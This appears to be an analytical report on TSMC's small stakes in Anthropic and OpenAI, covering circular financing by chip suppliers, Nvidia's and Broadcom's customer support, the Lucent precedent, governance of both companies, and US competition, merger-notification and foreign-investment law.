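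## Whether suppliers' investments inflate demand for AI chips

TSMC's investments in Anthropic and OpenAI are too small to inflate demand for its chips. If both companies spent the full $1 billion on computing, TSMC would probably get back about two hours' worth of sales. Other suppliers provide much more support. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic instead of rent, and Nvidia has guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations, mostly for OpenAI's data centres. TSMC makes some of the chips this support pays for, so it would lose orders if the support stopped.

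### A ledger for circular financing

Circular financing is an arrangement in which a supplier funds a customer that spends the money, directly or through others, on the supplier's products. Suppose a chip supplier pays 100 for new shares in an AI company. The AI company spends 60 on staff, electricity and other suppliers, and 40 on the first supplier's chips, which cost 10 to make. The supplier's accounts change as follows:

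| Step | Cash | Shares held | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier buys the shares | −100 | +100 | 0 | 0 |
| AI company buys chips | +40 | 0 | +40 | +40 |
| Supplier pays to make the chips | −10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Total | −70 | +100 | +40 | +30 |

The supplier reports a profit of 30 but has 70 less in cash. It is 30 better off if the shares keep their value, but 70 worse off if they become worthless, because it then loses 100 on them.

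The AI company records the 100 as money from shareholders, not as revenue. It treats the chips as equipment and spreads their cost over their useful life, which adds 8 a year to its expenses if they last five years. In the first year, the supplier reports 40 of revenue from the chips, while the AI company reports only 8 of expenses for them. This timing difference makes the industry as a whole look more profitable while spending is growing quickly.

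All of these entries can be correct and still mislead readers about demand. The 40 in sales overstates independent demand if the AI company could not have bought the chips without the supplier's money. But if other investors would have paid 100 for the same shares, the AI company would probably have bought the same chips anyway. Outsiders can rarely tell which is true, because the supplier's money is mixed with the company's other cash.

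The price of the shares matters too. If they were worth only 80, the supplier would in effect have given its customer a discount of 20. Accounting rules generally require the supplier to subtract such an overpayment from revenue, so it should report sales of 20 instead of 40. The seven suppliers in Anthropic's private placement did not overpay, because they paid the IPO price and the shares opened well above it.

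### How much could return to TSMC

TSMC receives roughly 4 cents of each dollar spent renting Nvidia accelerators, so it would get back about $39 million if the full $1 billion were spent that way. That is 0.024% of TSMC's 2026 revenue, which will be about $163 billion if the fourth quarter matches the third.

The most favourable estimate for custom chips was 13 cents per dollar of data-centre spending. At that rate, TSMC would get back $130 million, or about seven hours of its revenue. TSMC has so far invested only in Anthropic, which halves both figures.

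Selling new shares can also help a company borrow, so $1 billion of investment might support $2 billion or $3 billion of spending. Even $3 billion spent renting accelerators would bring TSMC less than its usual revenue in one day.

TSMC's investments in OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly have increased its 2026 sales, because it already had more orders for AI chips than it could fill, and an extra order would mostly have delayed another customer's.

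### The seven suppliers together

The seven placement buyers invested $26.0 billion in Anthropic, about 22% of the $119.5 billion total that Anthropic reported. The other $93.5 billion came from stock sold in the IPO, mostly to investors who do not sell computing to Anthropic and whose money does not return to them as revenue.

Together, the seven get back far more of Anthropic's spending than TSMC does, because they include cloud companies and chip designers that supply Anthropic. Under the same assumptions as for TSMC, if Anthropic spent Nvidia's $10 billion investment on renting Nvidia accelerators, about $3.9 billion would return to Nvidia as sales. That is a large part of the investment but only 3.4% of Nvidia's reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending on 25 October.

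The placement also contained less new supplier money than its size suggests, because Google and AMD had already promised $12.5 billion of it. If Nvidia's $10 billion had been promised too, only $3.5 billion was new. The earlier promises may have increased demand more than the placement did, since Anthropic could take them into account when it signed its computing contracts.

### Broadcom's notes

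When a supplier lends a customer the money to pay the supplier's bill, the whole amount returns to the supplier. Rijo reports that Broadcom has agreed to do this for Anthropic by accepting notes, or promises to pay later, for the equipment rent under an agreement effective 31 March 2026. KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* accurately describes this as lending, but Anthropic never receives any cash.

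The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Anthropic does not pay the interest in cash each quarter. Broadcom adds it to the debt, which then grows according to this formula:

debt after *n* quarters = original note × (1 + annual rate ÷ 4)ⁿ

A $1 billion note would grow to $1.56 billion after five years at 9% interest, or $1.90 billion at 13%. Broadcom would normally report that interest as income while it builds up, long before Anthropic paid any of it.

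The $42 billion limit is about a third of the $125.2 billion in rent Anthropic has agreed to pay under the Broadcom arrangement. It is also about two thirds of Broadcom's revenue in its 2025 financial year, a large amount to lend one customer.

Anthropic may never borrow much of this money. Zinner describes the borrowing as optional, and Anthropic has little reason to borrow at 9% now, with about $117 billion from the share sales. It would be most likely to issue notes when its cash was running low, which is also when the notes would be riskiest for Broadcom to hold.

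Broadcom has also helped bring in outside lenders. Epoch AI reports that funds managed by Apollo, Blackstone and several banks committed to lend $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google TPUs. The borrower is AI XPV Platform, which buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years.

Broadcom supports $30 billion of that debt, so it could lose money if Anthropic stopped paying. The lenders accepted the remaining $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support, which Epoch AI takes as evidence that investors will rely directly on Anthropic's credit. That is a fair reading, but it applies to only 13% of the debt, and Broadcom's support lowered the interest rate on the rest.

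### What Nvidia's $530 billion consists of

Parekh and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* both call the full $530 billion guarantees. The total is right, but the label is wrong. In its quarterly report for the period to 26 July, Nvidia (2026) listed these commitments:

| Commitment | Billions of dollars | Mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Supply and manufacturing capacity | 279 | Nvidia's own production |
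| Cloud services | 29 | Nvidia's own research |
| Data-centre leases for its own use | 25 | Nvidia's own engineering |
| Equity investments | 25 | AI developers and other companies |
| Capital expenditures | 8 | Nvidia's own operations |
| AI cloud agreements | 36 | Cloud companies that buy Nvidia equipment |
| Data-centre leases for others | 20 | Companies that will take over the leases |
| Guarantees | 108.5 | Customers' data centres |
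| Total | 530.5 | |

Guarantees make up only about a fifth of the $530 billion total. Guarantees, equity investments, AI cloud agreements and leases for others together provide about $190 billion of support for customers and partners. More than half of the total is purchases from Nvidia's suppliers.

Those supply commitments should reassure TSMC a little, although Nvidia says they are mainly for memory and manufacturing facilities and does not give TSMC's share. Nvidia can also cancel, reschedule or adjust some of the agreements before it places firm orders.

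The figures had grown again by October. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) gives supply commitments of $390 billion, up from $279 billion. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) gives a new total of $540 billion for suppliers and customers. That total probably excludes guarantees, since otherwise it should have risen by much more than $10 billion from July's $530 billion. Adding the latest guarantee ceiling would bring it to about $658 billion, which would be comparable to the July figure.

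Up to $105 billion of the guarantees covers leases for OpenAI at a data-centre campus in Ohio. Nvidia would have to pay if OpenAI defaulted in certain ways. The guarantees take effect as the builder, SB Energy, finishes each of nine phases, the first of which Nvidia expects in its 2029 financial year. They end early if OpenAI gets a good enough credit rating. In return, the site will use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions.

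This exclusivity links the support directly to sales. The initial leases cover about 4.25 gigawatts, and Nvidia expects roughly $40 billion of revenue per gigawatt from its current Rubin generation, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter*. The Ohio site could therefore bring Nvidia about $170 billion. If TSMC receives 10 cents of each dollar of Nvidia's sales, it would get about $17 billion over several years, more than 400 times what its own $1 billion investment might bring back. TSMC would owe nothing under the guarantee.

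The AI cloud agreements could overstate demand more directly. A cloud company buys Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia promises to rent the resulting capacity. The cloud company can stop renting to Nvidia whenever it finds a customer who pays more. If it finds none, Nvidia rents back the equipment it sold.

Nvidia had made no payments under its guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). That is only mildly reassuring, because the first phase of the Ohio site is still years from completion.

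Nvidia also spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to July, up from $1.2 billion in the same period of 2025. Gains on its shareholdings added $23.7 billion to its profit before tax, about 17% of the total. A fall in AI companies' values would therefore reduce Nvidia's reported profit even if its chip sales did not fall.

### The telecom equipment makers

Around 2000, makers of telecom equipment lent large amounts to their customers. By September 2000, Lucent, one of the largest makers, had committed up to $8.1 billion in customer loans and guarantees. In 1998 it had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to one customer, a young telephone company called Winstar. Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001.

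Lucent's revenue fell from $28.9 billion in its 2000 financial year to $12.3 billion in 2002, excluding businesses it had spun off, according to its annual reports. The company set aside roughly $3.5 billion for bad debts and customer loans in 2001 and 2002. The lost sales were a much larger problem than the bad loans, though some of those sales had depended on the loans.

Nvidia's support for customers is larger than Lucent's was, even relative to sales. The $190 billion from July is about 45% of the revenue Nvidia expects in its current financial year, while Lucent's commitments were about 28% of its 2000 revenue. But Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in one quarter, compared with about $1.2 billion for Lucent in all of 2000. Nvidia could therefore absorb larger losses than Lucent could, at least while its own sales hold up.

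卜's *英伟达表外承诺飙升至5300亿美元* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis thinks Nvidia's commitments could eventually exceed $1 trillion as its profits grow. SemiAnalysis also asks whether Nvidia could meet all of them in a downturn. That depends partly on how quickly Nvidia could cut its supply orders, including those to TSMC.

Another difference is that telecom companies laid far more optical fibre than they had traffic for, and much of it stayed unused for years, whereas AI companies are short of computing capacity in 2026. This shortage makes a sudden glut less likely in the next year, though that could change if AI companies are building too much for 2028.

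TSMC itself has little in common with Lucent. It has lent nothing to Anthropic or OpenAI and has announced no guarantees for them. It can lose no more on the shares than it pays for them.

### The critics and the replies

*Le géant taïwanais des semiconducteurs TSMC annonce un investissement de 1 milliard*, an article on the French technology site Developpez, describes TSMC's purchase as part of what it calls the circular financing of the AI bubble. It argues that investors struggle to measure real demand when suppliers, customers and investors all fund one another. This is a fair criticism of the industry, although TSMC's money is a tiny part of that financing.

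The Bank of England is more worried about debt. In its November 2026 Financial Stability Report, it called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The bank warned that these financing links make trouble in one area more likely to spread. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. TSMC's share purchases create no debt of this kind, but its chip orders depend on companies that borrow heavily.

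Tunguz (2026), a technology investor, found signs of strain in Nvidia's sales for the quarter to July. Customers were taking about 60 days to pay, up from 45, and owed Nvidia $63 billion. Sales to hyperscalers, the largest technology companies, grew 13% from the previous quarter, while sales to other customers grew 25%. Tunguz argued that Nvidia was financing the customers whose purchases offset the slower growth in sales to hyperscalers.

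Nvidia's next results weakened the second part of that argument, though one quarter is not conclusive. Sales to hyperscalers, the companies most able to pay with their own money, rose 23%, from $49 billion to $60.1 billion. They again grew faster than other data-centre sales, which rose about 19%.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and now its interim chief executive, told investors in August that "we're not making loans" and that independent investors assess each deal, according to The Next Web. Her statement is accurate but omits that a guarantee can cost Nvidia as much as a loan if the customer defaults. Investors seemed to take this view in July, when reports of the OpenAI guarantees roughly doubled the cost of insuring Nvidia's debt against default.

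In another reply, reported by Fortune (2026), Kress said that customers other than hyperscalers would provide about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. This half includes many of the smaller cloud companies that Nvidia supports, so it is weak evidence of independent demand, even though a wider range of customers would normally make demand safer. Gerut (2026), in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*, presented Nvidia's forecast of 70% growth as an answer to the company's critics. The forecast does not settle whether demand is independent, because customers could make some of those purchases with Nvidia's support.

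What people pay for AI services is better evidence. In April, Anthropic had more than 1,000 business customers each spending over $1 million a year, according to Digital Look. In the third quarter, it spent 58 cents on computing and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue, which implies revenue of about $17 billion. Customers' payments therefore more than covered its computing costs that quarter. Some of those customers are start-ups that rely on investors' money, but they are unlikely to account for most of the revenue.

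Because of its large operating losses, OpenAI depends more than Anthropic on investors and suppliers to fund its current rate of spending, so its orders are a less reliable sign of what customers will eventually pay for.

### What TSMC could lose

If TSMC completes both purchases and both stakes then become worthless, it would take a one-time loss of $1 billion. If its AI accelerator orders also fell and stayed low for a year, that would reduce sales in a business that probably brings in about 30% of TSMC's 2026 revenue, or $49 billion.

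The table assumes that each lost dollar of revenue reduces profit before tax by 75 cents, because TSMC would save on materials and electricity but would still have to pay for its factories. The table also assumes a 17% tax rate and no tax relief on the shares.

| Fall in accelerator revenue | Lost revenue | Lost profit after tax | Loss on both stakes | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $7.3 billion | $4.6 billion | $1.0 billion | $5.6 billion |
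| 30% | $14.7 billion | $9.2 billion | $1.0 billion | $10.2 billion |
| 50% | $24.5 billion | $15.3 billion | $1.0 billion | $16.3 billion |

With a 30% fall, TSMC's total loss would equal roughly 12% of its likely 2026 profit, and about nine tenths of that loss would come from lost orders. A 3.3% fall for one year would cost TSMC as much as losing both stakes.

The 15% case is close to what might happen if the leading AI developers stopped buying and nobody replaced them. Kress estimates that these companies will provide about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2026, according to EconoTimes. A 30% fall would require cloud companies to cut other spending too, which seems plausible if Anthropic or OpenAI failed and lenders became more cautious about AI in general.

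TSMC's queue of unfilled orders gives it some protection, because the first cancellations would shorten the queue before they reduced production. Other customers might take some of the spare wafer capacity, but advanced packaging lines would be harder to fill because AI chips use most of their output.

A slump in 2028 would hurt TSMC more than the table suggests. The company is spending more than $60 billion in 2026, mostly on capacity for later years. If $50 billion of that pays for equipment that TSMC writes off over five years, it adds $10 billion a year to costs whether or not there are chips to make.

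A shortage of money at the AI companies would probably cause the losses on both shares and orders. The share prices would probably fall first, then TSMC's revenue some months later as existing orders ran out.

TSMC's stakes and its chip orders would not necessarily shrink together. If Google took customers from Anthropic and OpenAI, both stakes could lose value while TSMC went on making about as many accelerators. Samsung could also take chip orders away from TSMC while the two AI companies prospered.

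### The share price falls of autumn 2026

TSMC's board approved the investments during a sharp fall in AI shares. On 5 November, five days before the board met, the Nasdaq Composite index dropped 5.5%. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors worried about AI financing, returns on AI spending and possible delays to data centres. An index of US-listed chip companies lost about a quarter of its value over October and November, and technology shares fell again on 4 December.

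Anthropic's shares fell with the others in November but reached a record in early December while chip companies' shares were falling. A few weeks of trading are weak evidence of what would happen in a serious AI slump.

Orders also showed no sign of falling yet. TSMC had record monthly revenue in October. On 17 November, Nvidia forecast $130 billion of revenue for its next quarter, up from $115.8 billion, although the forecast quarter has an extra week.

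Lower share prices could still reduce orders later by making it harder for AI companies and their suppliers to raise money. A company would have to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount, and lenders may want higher interest or a guarantee. This would probably affect OpenAI before Anthropic.

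## What influence the stakes give TSMC, and what competition law says

TSMC's Anthropic shares give it no practical say in the company's decisions, and its OpenAI stock probably wouldn't either. Its influence comes from making nearly all the accelerators both companies use. No public agreement gives OpenAI or Anthropic priority in TSMC's factories, or gives TSMC an early look at their plans. US competition law can apply to small stakes in rival companies, but the Anthropic purchase probably needed no antitrust filing, and a government challenge to it would almost certainly fail.

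### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has seven directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects four of them, and shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, according to Zinner. The co-founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of that vote, so they can fill the three seats even if every other shareholder objects.

Lichtenberg reports that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have their own class of stock, which carries votes only on certain matters. Suppliers have no role in these arrangements.

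Even if TSMC's shares were Class A stock, they would carry only about 0.035% of the general vote. Class N holders vote where Delaware law requires it, mainly on charter changes that would harm their class specifically. But Amazon and Google own most of the class, and TSMC less than 0.2%.

Cape Fear Advisors reports that Anthropic also caps Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%. Amazon held 14.6% of the outstanding stock after the placement, so its cap presumably uses a different share count. Anthropic's disclosures about principal holders and related parties depend on who owns voting stock, so they leave out these suppliers. A future deal between Anthropic and TSMC would not appear there merely because TSMC is a shareholder.

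Delaware law gives TSMC one unusual right. A shareholder with at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation can sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the company's public purpose. TSMC's Anthropic stake has been worth more than 200 times that since the IPO. In an unlisted company the minimum is 2% of the shares, so TSMC could not bring such a suit alone against OpenAI before an IPO. TSMC seems very unlikely to sue either company over this.

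### Who controls OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group PBC's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It does this through a class of stock called Class N. Anthropic also has a Class N stock, but it generally carries no vote.

OpenAI accepted these terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and in return the state did not object to the company's restructuring. The Foundation must approve any sale of the company. It must also approve any new shares that can vote on directors, except for some stock used in acquisitions. TSMC's preferred stock could therefore help elect directors only if the Foundation agreed in writing.

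Shareholders other than the Foundation have a little more power to remove directors than to choose them. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the change, reports that a two-thirds shareholder vote can dismiss directors. The other shareholders cannot dismiss more than a third of the board in any 12 months. When the restructuring closed in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If every share counted equally, the shareholders other than the Foundation would have needed about 90% of their combined votes to reach two thirds.

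Later funding rounds have reduced the Foundation's percentage, which makes such a vote somewhat easier to win. TSMC's 0.04% would matter only if the vote were extremely close, and it is not public whether its preferred stock could be voted.

Critics doubt how independent the Foundation is from the company. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a review of the first year under the agreement, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board. One is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The Foundation said he would attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The overlap may give the company's management more influence over the Foundation, but it gives none to a small outside investor.

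TSMC's board resolution mentions no vote, board seat or information right at OpenAI. An observer seat like Christiano's would be valuable to a supplier, because observers usually see the same papers as directors. OpenAI rarely has reason to offer such a seat for $500 million, but *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that it has extended its funding round, which leaves it in a weaker position than usual.

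### Influence through contracts

Some of Anthropic's other suppliers have rights that do not depend on votes. According to Rijo, Google can make up to $30 billion of its funding conditional on Anthropic's revenue targets, and the contracts behind Amazon's and Broadcom's financing set their own conditions. Zinner points out that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

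TSMC has no comparable contract on the public record. The 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed in October included five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, and Rijo's account of them lists none with TSMC. TSMC paid for its shares in full at closing, so it cannot threaten to withhold a later instalment.

### Could the AI companies get priority in TSMC's factories?

Faster access to chips would be worth far more to Anthropic or OpenAI than $500 million. But TSMC would have trouble providing that access, because neither company places most of the orders for the chips it uses. TSMC can make more accelerators for Nvidia, but Nvidia and its cloud customers decide where they go. Google could use extra TPUs to run its own models.

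OpenAI's custom chip, Jalapeño, is the clearest exception. TSMC could move wafers for Jalapeño ahead of other orders and be confident that OpenAI would benefit. Anthropic has no equivalent chip yet.

TSMC has long presented itself as neutral between customers. Its founder, Morris Chang, described it as everyone's foundry, and its stated mission is to be a trusted provider of technology and capacity to the whole industry. But it has never given all customers identical terms. Apple has often received most of the early output of a new process because it orders in huge volumes and commits early. During the chip shortage of 2021, TSMC reserved capacity for customers that paid in advance.

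TSMC's prices also vary by customer. Reuters reported in 2024 that TSMC had withdrawn a discount of about 40% from Intel after Intel's chief executive made public remarks about Taiwan's stability. So TSMC can favour or punish a customer without owning shares in any company. A large order or a prepayment is a more reliable way for a customer to get capacity than selling TSMC a small stake, because it directly reduces TSMC's risk in building a factory.

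Intel, TSMC and Samsung set a reassuring precedent in 2012, when they bought stakes in their equipment supplier ASML. The shares generally carried no votes, and ASML said that every chip manufacturer would have access to the results of the research the three investors funded. All three continued to compete for ASML's machines, and TSMC became the leading manufacturer with a smaller stake than Intel's.

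### What smaller chip designers could lose

If TSMC favoured a very large customer even slightly, small customers could lose much of their supply. Suppose a packaging line makes 100 units a month, of which the largest customer takes 60 and all the small designers together take 5. Giving the largest customer 5% more would require 3 extra units. If TSMC took those units from the small designers, the small designers' supply would fall by 60%.

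Those designers could not quickly switch to another foundry, because each foundry has its own design rules and engineers would have to redo much of a chip's layout. That can take a year or more, and by then a start-up may have run out of money, or a rival's newer chip may have made its own obsolete.

A start-up that suspected TSMC of passing hints to OpenAI or Anthropic might also delay sending its plans, or split its work between foundries at greater cost. There is no evidence that TSMC has passed on such hints, and for many years it has handled designs from companies that compete directly with each other, such as Nvidia and AMD.

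### What TSMC could learn about the AI companies

As an Anthropic shareholder, TSMC can ask to inspect some company records if it has a proper purpose, such as valuing its shares. Delaware narrowed this right in 2025, mostly to formal documents such as board minutes and financial statements, so it is of little use for forecasting how many accelerators Anthropic will want in 2029.

TSMC is more likely to hear about that through its chip business, as it could before it bought shares. Owning shares makes such knowledge a minor legal problem. If TSMC learned privately that a major Anthropic chip order was late, and the news was important enough to move the share price, it could not lawfully sell its Anthropic shares until the news was public. TSMC may often have such information, because Broadcom, Nvidia and AMD all send it forecasts. It could manage this by keeping its investment staff apart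 from its sales staff, or by scheduling its share sales in advance.

### Section 7 of the Clayton Act

The main US law on buying shares in other companies is Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which prohibits purchases that may "substantially" lessen competition. It has no minimum size and does not require the buyer to gain control. The merger guidelines that the US antitrust agencies issued in 2023 describe three ways in which a minority stake can do harm:

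- The investor influences how the company competes.
- The investor competes less hard itself, because it shares in its rival's profits.
- The investor gains access to sensitive information.

TSMC has no votes it could use to influence Anthropic. The second concern does not apply directly, because TSMC does not develop AI models and so does not compete with either company. The third concern, access to sensitive information, is more realistic, but TSMC can learn much more as a manufacturer than as a shareholder.

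An investor with stakes in two competitors may want them to compete less so that both earn higher profits. But TSMC mostly benefits from competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, because it leads both to buy more computing. TSMC has no directors on either company's board. If it had directors on both, Section 8 of the Clayton Act, which restricts competitors from sharing directors, could apply.

In the closest historical case, du Pont bought about 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919 and sold it paint and fabrics. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that the stake violated Section 7, because it had helped du Pont win that business and threatened to shut out competing suppliers. The equivalent complaint here would be that TSMC used its shares to keep Samsung from making Anthropic's chips. But du Pont was GM's largest shareholder, its shares carried votes, and its percentage stake was about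 500 times TSMC's stake in Anthropic. Samsung has also reportedly won the order for the first of Anthropic's chips.

Section 7 makes an exception for stock bought "solely for investment", as long as the buyer does not use it to lessen competition. TSMC might not qualify, because Kevin Zhang's public remarks about building a healthier AI ecosystem suggest that the company wanted more than returns. Even without the exception, the government would have to show probable harm to competition, which would be very difficult for a non-voting stake of 0.045%.

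The du Pont case also shows that the government can challenge a stock purchase decades later, since it sued 30 years after du Pont bought the stock. TSMC could therefore face a challenge later if it bought much more stock or attached conditions to its investment.

### Merger notification

Before some large share purchases, buyers must notify the US antitrust agencies and wait for their review. In 2026 the basic threshold was about $134 million, well below what TSMC paid for its Anthropic shares. But the requirement covers only voting securities, which the rules define by the right to vote for directors.

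Class N shares gain a vote only when TSMC sells them to an outsider, so TSMC itself never gets one. Even if the agencies treated the shares as convertible voting stock, the rules would exempt the purchase until the shares converted. TSMC therefore almost certainly did not have to file.

The OpenAI purchase probably needs no filing either, since only the Foundation appoints directors. If the preferred stock did count as voting stock, TSMC could rely on a second exemption, for investors that hold 10% or less and do not intend to take part in the company's basic business decisions. Seeking a board seat would put that exemption at risk. If the preferred stock converts into voting shares at an IPO, TSMC would have to check the rules again before the conversion.

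The agencies can investigate a purchase under Section 7 even if the buyer was exempt from reporting it.

### The FTC's report on AI partnerships

In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff published a study of three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could restrict other companies' access to computing resources and engineers, make it harder for AI developers to change suppliers, and give cloud companies sensitive information that their rivals lack. They did not conclude that any of the partnerships broke the law.

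The table compares the terms that the FTC staff found in some of those partnerships with what is public about TSMC and Anthropic.

| Term in some cloud partnerships | TSMC and Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Large equity stake or a share of revenue | 0.045% of the stock, no known revenue share |
| Rights to be consulted or to control some decisions | None disclosed |
| Exclusivity | None disclosed |
| Promise to spend the investment with the investor | None disclosed |
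| Exchange of confidential technical information | None disclosed as part of the investment |

TSMC has announced no agreement with OpenAI. If they sign one, the most worrying term would be a promise by OpenAI to use only TSMC for its custom chips. That could keep Samsung or Intel from winning a customer large enough to help them catch up with TSMC.

In November 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Google's partnership with Anthropic did not give Google "material influence", the lowest level of control that UK merger law covers. TSMC's stake is much smaller than Google's, so it would be odd for a regulator to take a harsher view of it.

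### Approval for foreign investment

TSMC is also a foreign investor in two American AI companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review even a small foreign stake in a company with sensitive technology if the stake comes with a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a role in decisions about the technology. TSMC's Anthropic shares have no known rights of this kind. Negotiating an observer seat at OpenAI might bring that purchase under CFIUS review, which is a good reason for TSMC not to ask for one.

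Taiwanese companies generally need approval from the Ministry of Economic Affairs before making a large investment abroad. The long-standing threshold was NT$1.5 billion, and TSMC's Anthropic purchase cost about NT$16.5 billion. Lawmakers strengthened the system in 2025, partly so that the government could refuse investments that threatened national security.

Whether this purchase needed approval depends on where the money came from. The buyer, TSMC Partners, is registered in the British Virgin Islands. If it used money it already held abroad, the purchase may not have counted as a new investment from Taiwan, but TSMC would probably have needed approval to send it new capital. News reports of the purchase mention no application. The sale closed ten days after TSMC's board approved it, so TSMC had probably either applied in advance or used money already abroad. An unfinished application could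 also partly explain why TSMC has not announced an OpenAI purchase, though OpenAI's slow funding round is a more likely reason.

### Chip manufacturing as a way to regulate AI

Governments that want to limit AI development have few physical things to control. Anyone can copy software, and researchers can carry ideas across borders. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argued that chips are easier to regulate because large data centres are detectable, officials can count chips and deny them to particular users, and very few companies can make them. TSMC is the most important of those companies.

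The US has already used export rules to limit whom TSMC can supply. After it tightened them in 2020, TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese company Huawei. The rules applied to TSMC's factories in Taiwan because TSMC uses American equipment and software. In January 2025 the US also made foundries responsible for some of the work of checking whether chips are restricted, by requiring them to presume that many advanced chips were restricted AI chips unless an approved designer or packaging company showed otherwise.

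Sastry, Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the method has weaknesses. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given result, and restrictions give other countries a reason to build their own factories. Control over chips could also concentrate power in whoever allocates them. A limit at the foundry is imprecise, since the same accelerator can train a dangerous model or run a hospital's software.

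A foundry that owned a large part of two leading AI companies might resist such limits, or apply them less strictly to its own investments. TSMC has a strong reason to resist them even without the shares, because lost accelerator orders would cost it far more than a fall in the shares' value.

The comparison is similar for ordinary business decisions. If Anthropic's profit rose by $1 billion, TSMC's portion would be about $450,000. If Anthropic spent another $1 billion on renting Nvidia accelerators, TSMC would earn roughly $24 million after tax, more than 50 times as much. TSMC would have to own about 2.4% of Anthropic for a dollar of Anthropic's profit to be worth as much to TSMC as a dollar of that spending. At the 3 December share price, that stake would cost about $39 billion.
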